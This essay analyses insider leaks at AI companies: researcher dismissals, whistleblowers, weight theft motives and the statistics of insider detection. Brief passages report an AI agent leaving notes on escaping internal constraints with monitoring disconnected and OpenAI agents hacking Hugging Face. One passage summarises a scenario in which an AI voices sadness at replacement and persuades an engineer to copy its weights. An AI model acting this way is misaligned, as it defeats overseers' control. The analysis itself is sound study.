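Balesni was working on industry-wide commitments to keep AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of dangerous intentions. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could follow. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

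OpenAI has not said publicly which of Balesni's actions it objected to. Companies could hardly negotiate such an agreement without telling one another something about their plans, so his contacts presumably included people at rival developers. A security team that looked only at the recipients might have trouble distinguishing this from an engineer supplying a future employer. It would also need to know what the material contained and whether OpenAI's leaders had approved the work. Executives can support a project without approving every document sent out for it, so both accounts of Balesni's conduct could be sincere.

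Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to access it for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove her access, but IT didn't. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

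As Wang describes it, this accusation doesn't involve a leak, because it doesn't allege that anyone outside OpenAI received the messages. OpenAI has not made public any evidence that she read them deliberately or passed them on.

On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns that the technique made the model harder to monitor. The three researchers deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They also argue that they had no reason to leak the information, because the article undermined their work on agreed limits between companies.

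That argument is plausible for Balesni, whose negotiations depended on trust, but it isn't conclusive. Someone worried about unmonitorable models could also have leaked the story in the hope that publicity would force OpenAI to change course. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse the three of being the source. The researchers also mention a rumour about a shared memo from the board. They say OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, and they think it is based on a mistake.

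### Is it a leak if the company's rules were unclear?

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say that conduct the company treated as normal in September became grounds for dismissal a month later. Aschenbrenner made almost the same complaint in 2024. Similar complaints more than two years apart make it more likely that OpenAI's informal habits were looser than its written rules. But the earlier case also weakens the later complaint a little, because news organisations covered Aschenbrenner's dismissal widely, and by 2026 safety staff had some warning that OpenAI might punish them for sharing material with outside researchers.

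OpenAI has ordinary reasons to say so little. Employers seldom discuss individual employees' conduct, and describing a mishandled secret can reveal it again. The researchers have good reasons to present their conduct favourably, but many people inside OpenAI could contradict their claims about permission, IT requests and conversations with executives if they were false.

Korbak and Balesni acknowledge giving information to outsiders but deny that they went beyond their jobs. Wang denies deliberately misusing her access. On the public evidence, it would be wrong to count any of the three as a leaker, though OpenAI's unpublished findings could change that.

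Their convictions, at least, are well documented. In September, Tech Times UK reports, Balesni wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and Wang warned about the danger of rushing towards self-improving AI. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked these remarks to the dismissals. Concern about the pace of AI was also common at OpenAI, where 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so the researchers' views did little to set them apart.

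### Critics who left without taking documents

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and left in August 2024. That October he told *The New York Times* that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training its models on copyrighted material from the internet. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Balaji left because of this belief and because he had concluded that chatbots like ChatGPT did society more harm than good.

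Balaji also published an essay on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He argued that ChatGPT could replace some of the sources it had learned from, such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which he said had lost visitors after ChatGPT appeared. He proposed a mathematical way to estimate how closely a model's output depends on its training data. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected this. Meyer points out that Balaji was a computer scientist, not a lawyer, and that many copyright lawyers expected the fair use defence to succeed.

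Balaji clearly acted out of conviction, but it is doubtful whether he leaked anything. The law, the Stack Overflow traffic data and the mathematics in his argument were all available to outsiders. He did describe OpenAI's internal attitude to data, recalling that people had thought a research project could train on almost anything. A company might regard that as confidential, but it reveals much less than a list of the copied works would. His statements mattered mainly because he had worked on the models, which made readers and lawyers more inclined to take his argument seriously.

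Ed Newton-Rex, the former head of audio at Stability AI, had made a similar argument about fair use when he quit in November 2023. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, was even less of a leaker. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, complaining that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. But he had shown drafts of his resignation essay to several people, including Altman. OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models for his independent work, and he had not yet decided whether to accept, because it might make him seem less independent.

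Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He warned in a post on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had more than 115 million views within days. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon had been there for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Coxon presented this as proof that he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology.

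The forfeited shares are good evidence that he didn't resign for money. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's rival, but his warning was about the whole industry, and OpenAI's shares would probably lose value too if governments acted on it. A desire for attention is harder to rule out, since anyone who publishes a warning wants people to read it.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it might do so in future. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He knew this from his daily work, but it wasn't a secret, because Balesni had studied the same behaviour at an outside organisation, Apollo Research, before he joined OpenAI. Coxon was due to testify in October before the New York City Council, whose speaker had asked AI whistleblowers to come forward,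 according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He can reasonably be called a whistleblower because he reported a suspected danger, but Mills's article doesn't indicate that he took or released any confidential documents.

A former employee can leak without taking a document, for example by describing an unreleased model from memory in an interview. But critics such as Coxon and Balaji mostly offered judgements about their work, which are much harder for a company to claim as its property. Neither needed a secret file to make his main point, whereas Snowden needed documents because few people would have believed his description of the NSA's programmes without them.

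### Would a believer in open AI release the weights?

Some people in the field believe that everyone should be able to use, study and alter advanced AI. An insider who believes this could achieve that goal directly and permanently by publishing a closed model's weights. This would be the most damaging kind of ideological leak for a developer, and the motive could be quite unlike the safety concerns of Korbak or Coxon.

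Neither the LLaMA leak nor the Miqu leak came from the developer's staff, so they are not examples of insiders disclosing information out of conviction. If an employee had posted a leading closed model, people would almost certainly have noticed, but an older model, or one from a smaller company, might attract little attention. Someone who posted weights anonymously could have any motive, including revenge.

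An employee who believes in open access can also join a developer that publishes its weights, which is easier than leaking. Open models soon catch up with closed ones, so such an employee may not think releasing one closed model is worth the risk of prosecution. Someone who objects to a particular hidden danger has less reason to wait, because another company's open model won't reveal it.

### How the cases compare

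The table follows each person's own account where only one side has given details.

| | Material | Recipient | Edited beforehand? | How the person became known | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Brainstorming document on safety and security | Three outside researchers | Yes | Press report on his dismissal | Dismissed, turned down shares |
| Izmailov | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press report on his dismissal | Dismissed |
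| Korbak | Communications about the Hugging Face inquiry | METR | Not stated | Press report on his dismissal | Dismissed |
| Balesni | Material on keeping models monitorable | Outside parties | Yes | Press report on his dismissal | Dismissed |
| Wang | An executive's email, opened by accident | None reported | Does not apply | Press report on her dismissal | Dismissed |
| Balaji | His own analysis of copyright | A newspaper and the public | No documents reported | Spoke under his own name | Had already left |
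| Coxon | His own warning about AI | The public | No documents reported | Spoke under his own name | Resigned, gave up future shares |

Aschenbrenner and Balesni shared material with a few specialists and say they removed sensitive details first. Manning sent hundreds of thousands of documents, more than she could have read. The difference may reflect purpose more than personality, since a researcher who wants comments on a draft, or wants companies to reach an agreement, has no use for a huge archive. The contrast also relies on Aschenbrenner's and Balesni's own accounts, because the edited documents are not public.

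Five of the seven people were employees OpenAI dismissed. This could mean that OpenAI's staff share more than others, that OpenAI punishes sharing more severely, or that reporters pay more attention to OpenAI. Seven people are too few to tell, especially as the table would not include cases where a company quietly warned an employee for the same behaviour.

### Leaks from people nobody can name

Journalists learn a great deal about AI companies from anonymous sources. In 2024, sources told *Fortune* that OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release. They might have been worried safety researchers trying to protect the public, employees who had lost an argument with the commercial team, or people who enjoyed being useful to a reporter, as Donald Sachtleben apparently did.

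The subject of a leak is a poor guide to the leaker's motive. Counting every anonymous story about AI safety as ideological would make ideological insiders look far more common than mercenary ones, who have no reason to contact reporters. Some of these stories may not be leaks, because executives sometimes deliberately give reporters information anonymously.

The dismissals are an example. An anonymous source told *The Information* that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for leaking. In 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news about Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who say they didn't give it to the press. It is unknown whether the person who did was acting for OpenAI, against it or for private reasons.

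## What would each kind of insider take, and who would receive it?

A mercenary insider would usually take something that a rival or a state would pay for, such as a training method, and secretly supply it to one recipient. An ideological insider's choice would depend on their beliefs. Someone alarmed by failed safety tests would want people to see the results. Someone who thinks everyone should have access to powerful AI would want to release the model itself, which the person worried about safety would probably consider a disaster.

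### One file, two motives

Dana, the engineer who copied a report on a cheaper training method and some failed safety tests, could give it to one competitor, sell it to five or have it published. Her choice depends on what she wants, as a simple calculation shows.

If Dana is a seller, her gain is the money she receives less her expected penalty:

seller's gain = n × P − q × C

Here n is the number of buyers, P is the price each pays, q is her chance of getting caught, and C is the loss she would suffer if caught. P falls as n rises, because a cheaper training method gives a company less of an advantage when its competitors use it too.

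If she is a believer, her gain is the expected effect of the disclosure less the same penalty:

believer's gain = s × V − q × C

V is the dollar value she places on the change she hopes for, and s is the chance that the disclosure will bring it about. In this example, she hopes the company will withdraw the dangerous model and values that outcome at $20 million, while getting caught would cost her $5 million. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

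| | One competitor | Five competitors | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per buyer | $3 million | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Total price | $3 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Chance of getting caught | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected penalty | $0.5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Seller's gain | $2.5 million | −$1 million | −$3 million |
| Chance that the company withdraws the model | 0% | 0% | 25% |
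| Expected effect | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |
| Believer's gain | −$0.5 million | −$2 million | $2 million |

If Dana is motivated by money, her best option is to sell to a single competitor, because five buyers together would pay her less than one and any of them might expose her. If she is acting on her beliefs and wants the model withdrawn, publishing would serve her better than a secret sale, since a competitor could not reveal the test results without also revealing how it got them.

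With these numbers, publication is worth the risk to the believer only if she thinks it has more than a 15% chance of working. But the calculation uses the same penalty for her and the seller, and an unpaid leak to a newspaper would probably bring a lighter one. If getting caught cost her $1 million instead of $5 million, a 3% chance of success would be enough.

Publication isn't always best for a believer, either. Suppose a state official had only a 12.5% chance of getting the model withdrawn, but Dana had a 5% chance of being punished for going to the official. Her gain would be $2.25 million, slightly more than from publication. Someone like Kendall Myers, who wanted to help Cuba, would want a single secret recipient, as most sellers would.

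Some sellers would want more than one buyer. A thief could sell the same weights repeatedly to criminals who want a model without safeguards, because they may not care how many other people have it. This would be harder with rivals, who pay for an advantage over each other. Even the sales to criminals might not last long, since any buyer could post the file for free.

Even if Dana sells to only one buyer, she can't prove that she hasn't kept a copy to sell elsewhere. A cautious buyer might pay in instalments or offer her a job to give her a reason to keep the secret. Linwei Ding had a similar reason to keep Google's designs from competitors, though he wasn't selling them, because he wanted to build a company on them.

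### Which beliefs point to which secrets?

The table matches some convictions that people at AI companies might act on with the material each would probably lead them to take.

| Conviction | Likely material | Intended recipient | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone should have access to advanced AI | Weights, code | The public | Conjecture about developers' own staff |
| The company is neglecting a danger | Test results, incident records | Safety groups, journalists, regulators | Documented sharing of safety material, but the people involved deny leaking |
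| A few companies or governments will have too much power | Plans, contracts | Journalists, legislators | Conjecture |
| A particular state deserves help | Algorithmic secrets, weights | That state or its companies | Documented for government spies, unproven as the main motive at AI companies |
| A particular model matters, or could suffer | That model's weights | The insider, or someone who would preserve the model | Conjecture, based on a published scenario |

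The closest case to an open-access leak is the 2024 release of Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, discussed it in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that Mistral's chief executive had blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer and joked that the person might consider crediting the company.

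That doesn't establish what the employee believed. Mistral had shared the model quite freely with customers, and Meta had planned to release LLaMA anyway, so neither leaker had much reason to expect severe consequences. Someone who published a closely guarded model would probably need a stronger motive.

There is more evidence for leaks of safety material, but much of it comes from anonymous sources. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a July 2026 Reuters report on OpenAI's internal tests. Three people familiar with the matter said that an AI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. One of them said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. As with other anonymous leaks, readers can't tell the sources' motives from the subject of the leak.

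No one whom OpenAI, Google or xAI has publicly accused is known to have acted from a fear of concentrated power. In principle, someone with that fear would take documents showing who will control the technology, such as a government contract or a plan to keep the best models for internal use. But the same fear could also be a reason to release model weights. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2026 that it seems dangerous to regard "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path for AI. An employee who agreed with him might think that publishing a model would do more good than publishing a contract. Someone who feared one country's dominance might secretly help its rival.

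Someone loyal to a state could give it algorithmic secrets or model weights. The state could use the weights to run the model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, a grand jury indicted three engineers in San Jose for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. They allegedly transferred confidential data to several unauthorised locations, including Iran. Even if prosecutors prove this, a file's location doesn't show that a government received it or that the sender wanted to help that government.

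The table lists the people an insider would want to reach, but the material may go to someone else. Nevo expects skilled recruiters to build a story around what the target already believes. A recruiter might claim to represent an organisation working to make AI available to everybody when approaching an employee who favours open access. For an employee who wants more transparency, the recruiter could pose as a journalist who would report on a model's abilities without releasing it.

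Sometimes recruiters don't need to lie. Ana Montes had a clerical job at the Department of Justice when she spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence heard about it and contacted her. The secrets she later supplied included the identities of undercover American officers in Cuba.

### An engineer who is attached to a model

An insider might also steal a model because of feelings about the model itself. No such case is publicly known, but *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) includes one among five invented scenarios about how an AI might persuade people to weaken their control over it.

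In the scenario, Marcus is a co-founder and the lead security engineer of an AI company, and his colleagues think of him as unusually strict. Over three months he secretly comes to rely on the company's internal AI for emotional support. The AI expresses sadness that a newer version will probably replace it. Marcus worries that the new version won't have the personality he loves, so he copies the model for himself and tells himself this will do little harm. Months later the company retires the model because it was badly misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicted with what people intended, but Marcus still has his copy.

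Marcus has no buyer and no ideological cause. He takes the model for a personal benefit, but calling him a mercenary would be odd. By a strict definition he hasn't leaked the model, since nobody else receives it. In most recruitments, someone outside the organisation wants a secret and persuades an insider to supply it. Here the AI persuades the insider to take its own weights.

In a footnote, Levy and colleagues suggest another version in which a few important employees believe that the AI is sentient and deserves to be free. These would be ideological insiders, and they might choose a different recipient. Marcus wants a companion, so a private copy is enough for him. An insider who only wanted the model to survive could publish it, since a release is permanent, but one who worried about its welfare might not want strangers to alter or mistreat it.

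An insider like Marcus would be unusual in leaving behind a newer and more capable model, which would be worth more to almost any buyer. He has no use for it, or for training methods or chip designs.

Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers, most of whom had not studied AI persuasion, to assess the five scenarios. On average, they estimated that a misaligned AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. They disagreed about the emotional attachment scenario. One thought an experienced security lead might be among the people least inclined to treat an AI like a person, while another thought it depended on persuasion more obviously than any of the other scenarios.

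A survey of eight people can't show how often this would happen, and the scenario was written to be plausible. But the survey gives a reason to think someone could steal weights without wanting money or caring about AI policy.

### Why would a safety researcher oppose a weight leak?

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two letters published within four days of each other in July 2026. More than 50 companies signed one in favour of open-weight models, which they said would widen access, support economic growth and increase competition. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the other, *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition that was also popular at OpenAI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve too quickly for people to oversee, and they asked the US government to support international work on ways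 to control the pace of AI development.

A person could sign both. The companies didn't ask for every model to be open, and they wrote in their letter about reserving the most capable systems for the hardest problems. But the two concerns conflict when an insider is deciding whether to publish a leading closed model.

Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly would usually regard that release as a harm, because it would give every competitor a better starting point and let people remove the safeguards. Supporters of open models reply that defenders would have the model too. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, thinks attackers would generally have the advantage. For example, a model that helped someone release a deadly pathogen might also help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready.

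Safety-minded people mostly ask for information. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the blogger Linch called for outside auditors, logs of what untested models do, reports of serious incidents and openness about capabilities. A leaker could supply some of this without publishing any weights.

An open-access believer might dislike that kind of leak for the opposite reason. Records of a model giving dangerous advice would help anyone arguing for tighter restrictions on open models. So each of these ideological insiders might try to stop the other, and a company would misunderstand both if it treated them as one group.

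A person worried about safety might still take weights to give a copy to a trusted laboratory, since some research on what happens inside a model is impossible without them. Nevo also imagines a recruiter telling someone who wants slower progress that AI companies must lose their financial incentive to build more powerful models. Publishing a company's best model would certainly hurt its sales, but competitors could then use the model in their own research, so publishing it seems a poor way to slow progress.

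### Do believers do wider damage?

Believers probably do more damage than sellers when they leak the weights of a very capable model, because a seller usually gives a secret to one recipient, while a believer may give it to the whole world. Suppose a million people download the weights, and one in 100,000 of them wants to use the model to kill large numbers of people (both numbers are invented). The developer would have no way to cut off those ten people.

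Somebody would probably try. Nevo points out that less than a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, someone published an agent based on it whose goal was to destroy humanity. It didn't get far, because agents at the time were bad at planning.

A secret buyer may be far more capable than any of those ten people. A state could run a stolen model in large data centres and use it for hacking or surveillance, and the developer might never know. The harm therefore depends on how many recipients there are, what they can do with the material, and whether anyone else gets a chance to respond.

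The case of two former Twitter employees shows how much the harm from a leak can depend on a single recipient. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes an alleged scheme to give representatives of Saudi Arabia private information about certain users. The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* reports that Abouammo, one of the former employees, was found guilty of acting as a foreign government's agent and of money laundering, though not of five of the fraud charges. A user who has criticised a government anonymously has more reason to fear that government than any other recipient, and it makes little difference if nobody else sees the data.

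Ideological leaks also vary widely in size. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he showed an edited document to three researchers. Chelsea Manning released files in bulk, which exposed Afghans who had helped American forces. Edward Snowden's archive was also huge, but journalists published little of it.

The table compares the main harms to expect if each recipient gets each kind of material. The entries are judgements, because there are too few cases to measure.

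| Recipient | Safety records | Algorithmic secrets | Weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival company | Little harm, because the rival can't easily use them openly | The owner loses its lead over that rival | The rival can use the model internally but would risk exposure by selling it |
| A foreign state | It learns where the safeguards fail | Its own later models improve | It can use the model in secret, without safeguards |
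| A regulator or safety group | Little harm if it keeps them confidential | Little harm, unless someone steals them again | Serious harm if its security is weaker than the developer's |
| A journalist | Embarrassment, with dangerous details probably left out | Little harm if the story omits the method | Serious harm if the journalist's copy escapes |
| The public | People who want to misuse the model can read them too | Every competitor gains | Permanent access for anyone with enough computing power |

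Publishing safety records may do more good than harm, especially if someone removes instructions for getting around the safeguards. Secretly selling the same records to a hostile state would have all the disadvantages without the public benefit. For weights, it is less clear whether publication or a secret sale is worse, because publication reaches more people who might misuse the model but also lets defenders study it.

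Ideological insiders do wider damage than mercenary ones mainly when they publish model weights or large unedited collections of internal material. No AI company employee is known to have published a leading closed model. Safety researchers, who account for most of the known disputes over ideological leaks at AI companies, usually have good reasons not to publish one.

### Does the recipient predict harm better than the motive?

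The harm from a leak arguably depends on what was taken and who received it, whatever the insider's motive. If two people give the same file to the same foreign laboratory on the same day, the laboratory's engineers can use the method it describes equally well whether the source wanted money or believed in the country's government. The Myerses and Aldrich Ames had different motives but did a similar kind of harm.

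Deception strengthens this argument. Gregg Bergersen thought he was helping Taiwan, but his information went to Beijing. An investigator judging by his motive would have expected much less harm than a leak to Beijing could do.

The counterargument is that nobody knows the recipient in advance. A company trying to prevent a leak has to think about what its employees might want, and their motives affect which recipients they would consider. Nobody could have predicted from Manning's motive that WikiLeaks would receive the documents, but the motive made a sale to Russia or China unlikely.

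Motive also affects what insiders take, how much they edit it, and whether they leak again. An employee who wants to prove that a company lied may need to keep the original wording. An insider who wanted to expose one failed test may have nothing more to disclose, but one who needs money may come back with more files when the money runs out.

After a leak, the recipient and the material are therefore better guides to harm than the motive. If investigators know that a state has a model's weights, learning that the thief was in debt will hardly change their assessment of what the state can do with them. Before a leak, motive is more useful, but only if it is specific. An "ideological" employee's likely recipient could be a safety group, a foreign government or the public, but knowing that the employee thinks closed models are unjust narrows the possibilities a great deal.

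Motive can still affect how useful the same file is to the same recipient. An engineer who takes a training method to a rival in return for a job can also explain it, fix mistakes and recall which alternatives failed. If a stranger posts the same document online, the rival's engineers have to work this out themselves.

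## Which kind of insider is easier to detect?

Mercenary insiders are probably easier to spot before they act, because debts, second jobs and dealings with a buyer can all attract attention. An ideological insider may show no sign except an opinion that hundreds of colleagues share. Motive makes little difference to how easily an insider is caught copying files. An employer will usually notice a published leak much sooner than a secret sale, but that difference depends on who receives the material rather than on the insider's motive. Ideological insiders who secretly supplied a foreign state have gone undetected for as long as those who sold secrets.

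### What might an employer notice beforehand?

A seller may have visible debts, though many honest employees do too. Unexplained wealth is more suspicious, but it appears only after the buyer has paid, so it can't help prevent the first sale.

Finding a buyer is also risky. In all three of Herbig's cohorts, volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of likely embassies. The FBI also poses as a buyer. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer, retired in 1989 on terms he resented and took classified Navy documents with him. He later offered them for $100,000 in an FBI sting and pleaded guilty.

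AI engineers talk to recruiters all the time, and many have family or former classmates at companies abroad, so an engineer who wants a better job can look for one without visiting an embassy. Linwei Ding's secret jobs in China were a much better warning sign than such contacts, but Google learned about his company only through an outside tip.

An undeclared job narrows the search for a thief because few honest people have one. Suppose 20 of a company's 5,000 employees secretly work for a competitor, and two of the 20 are stealing (the numbers are invented). An investigator who found the 20 would have a group in which one in ten was a thief.

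Ideological insiders rarely stand out as clearly as mercenary ones. Someone who thinks the company is hiding a danger may have good reviews, no debts and no outside employer. Manning and Snowden both had conflicts at work, but so do many mercenary insiders and many people who never take anything. An ideological insider who has decided to leak can also hide their disagreement by no longer arguing in meetings.

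### The critical-path model

In 2015, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, combined such signs into a model that other researchers now treat as a leading account of how a trusted employee becomes a threat. It has four elements, which tend to build up roughly in this order:

- **Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with competing interests.
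- **Stressors** are personal, professional or financial events that put pressure on someone, such as a bereavement or a bad review.
- **Concerning behaviour** includes arguments, absences, security violations and unreported foreign travel.
- **A poor organisational response** means that the employer ignores the behaviour, investigates it badly or makes things worse.

Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Manning. She had suffered bullying and family disruption, and the Army had reprimanded her for posting online a video of the inside of a secure facility. A supervisor had recommended discharging her, and the Army ignored psychological advice not to deploy her.

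An employer can do the most about the fourth element. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. Google's first inquiry into Ding failed in the opposite way, by accepting his signed statement that he had deleted any confidential files.

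The evidence for the model comes from studying people after they were caught. In one 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed anything over. Employers had already noticed concerning behaviour in 80% of the offenders. In another study, 20 of 24 convicted spies had difficulties with alcohol. In 31% of the attacks covered by research on the financial sector, someone else, most often a coworker, knew about the insider's plans.

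These percentages are of little use for prediction without a comparison group. If 60% (an invented figure) of honest employees also had a bad experience at work over the same period, insiders would be only 1.3 times as likely to have had one. Researchers who know how a case ended may also see warnings in behaviour that nobody would otherwise remember. Insiders who showed no signs would be less likely to get caught, and so to appear in the studies.

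Shaw and Sellers accept much of this. They write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", that most people with the predispositions never act, and that a good response can stop someone from going on to do harm. They recommend the model mainly for assessing employees who have already drawn attention.

Defense Department researchers were similarly cautious. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts to decide whether the department should give psychological tests to more, or even all, of its applicants. They found solid evidence linking some personality traits and mental health problems to insider attacks, but thought mass testing was premature because it would be expensive, applicants would lie to get hired, and a test at hiring would miss people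 whose circumstances changed later. The preface to their report calls the critical-path model descriptive, not predictive.

The model also seems to suit some motives better than others. It fits Aldrich Ames well, since he drank heavily, needed money and had a record of alcohol-related violations. It's harder to apply to someone who leaks because of what their employer is doing, since the main stressor may be a company decision that every colleague experiences too. Foreign travel and a history of immigration can also count as risk signs under the model, and at an AI company they would apply to many innocent researchers.

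### Why are most suspicious people innocent?

Leaking is rare, so even an accurate test would mostly flag people who will never leak. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and five of them will leak. A test that catches 90% of future leakers and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else would be better than any known test, but it would still flag about 100 people who will never leak and only four or five who will.

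| | Future leakers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 99.9 | 104.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 4,895.1 | 4,895.6 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

The test produces about 100 false alarms for 4.5 correct ones, so only one in 23 people it flags is a future leaker. Catching every leaker would hardly improve this, because there are only five to catch. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.2% of innocent people instead of 2%, it would produce about ten false alarms, and nearly a third of the people it flagged would be future leakers.

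Combining different signs can help in the same way. A second test, equally accurate and unrelated to the first, would reduce the 104 flagged people to about four leakers and two innocent employees. This is the best argument for a model with several elements, but the signs in the critical-path model are related. A divorce may lead someone to drink more, fall into debt and argue with a manager, so the second and third signs add much less than the calculation assumes.

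Real cases are of little help because, as Wilder notes, too few spies have been arrested for a proper statistical analysis of who will become one.

Now suppose the company uses dissent as its test. Of the 5,000 employees, 400 openly criticise its policies, and four of the five future leakers are among them. A critic is then about 46 times as likely to leak as any other employee, but 99% of critics will never leak. If the company investigated all 400, it would investigate 396 innocent people and miss the fifth leaker, who did not openly criticise its policies.

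An employer looking for sellers has the same problem if it relies on debt. A sign such as an undeclared job at a competitor works better because it is rarer and because hiding the job may already break the employee's contract. Holding a critical opinion usually breaks no rule, so finding a critic doesn't give an investigator a violation to pursue.

### What would 394 signatures tell OpenAI?

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called for ways to control the pace of AI development, is a real example. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of its 1,171 signatories worked at OpenAI, close to the 400 critics in the invented company.

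Signing the petition was hardly a sign of rebellion at OpenAI, however, since the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and that Anthropic's chief executive signed. Employees of Google and Meta had also joined by 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

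Signing the petition could mean something different at Meta. Huxiu reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against this kind of thinking on the same day, yet Meta's chief scientist signed. An outsider comparing the signatories with leaks would therefore be grouping people who agreed with their employers with people who did not.

If one OpenAI employee in every thousand were a future leaker, as in the invented company, a random group of 394 would contain 0.4 of them on average. Even if four future leakers had signed the petition, 99% of the signatories would be innocent. There is no public evidence that any future leakers signed it.

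### What shows up during the copying?

If Dana had permission to read the report she copied, she didn't need to break into anything, and the company's records would look the same whether she meant to give it to a rival or a journalist.

How much an insider copies, and whether it fits their job, matters more for detection than their motive. Colleagues noticed Jack Teixeira reading intelligence outside his job, while Snowden's and Ding's copying fitted their work more easily. The three had different motives, but those differences didn't make one more conspicuous than another.

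Motive can still affect how much an insider copies and when. The amount is a slightly less useful clue than the timing. Someone who wants to expose one failed test may take a single report, which is much harder to notice than a whole archive, but Manning was a believer and took hundreds of thousands of documents, and a seller might need only one good method. Many of the thefts in the CERT research happened close to a resignation. A company that checks recent downloads when people give notice should therefore catch more employees taking work to a rival than employees who leak and stay.

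### Can software find the insider?

Some systems estimate how likely a person is to do harm, while others look for unusual network activity. The shortage of real cases is a problem for both.

Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues took the first approach in 2013. They used earlier research to build a statistical model of what might motivate a malicious insider, then measured its variables in a survey of ordinary people. They adjusted the model on half of the data and tested it on the other half. This was a sensible way to check how the variables relate to each other, but it could not show that the model would identify a thief, because the respondents were not known to be thieves.

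Researchers who study network activity often use artificial data from CERT, because employers seldom release records of real staff. The data imitates the logins, emails and file use of people at an invented company. One invented insider starts working late, uploads material to WikiLeaks and leaves. Another looks for a job with a competitor and takes data before going. Software can learn to find both, but they behave as the designers imagined such people would, and an insider who copies one familiar report in the middle of the afternoon would resemble neither.

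The proportion of insiders in the data also matters. One version of the CERT data has 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious, and a later version has 4,000 employees, only five of whom are malicious. In the first, the imaginary 90% test would produce 63 correct alarms and about 19 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms would be right. In the second, it would produce 4.5 correct alarms and 80 false ones. A detector that looks excellent in an experiment can therefore be almost unusable at a real company because insiders are rarer there, even if it is just as good at telling them from other people.

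Software that checks everyone daily can also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of people each day, a company of 5,000 gets five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 in a working year. Security staff who have dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. A language model could help by reading the files and judging whether they fit the person's current project, but AI researchers have good reasons to read about each other's projects.

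### From a published secret to a suspect

Publication tells an employer that somebody has leaked. It doesn't reveal who did it, and for a long time American investigators rarely found out.

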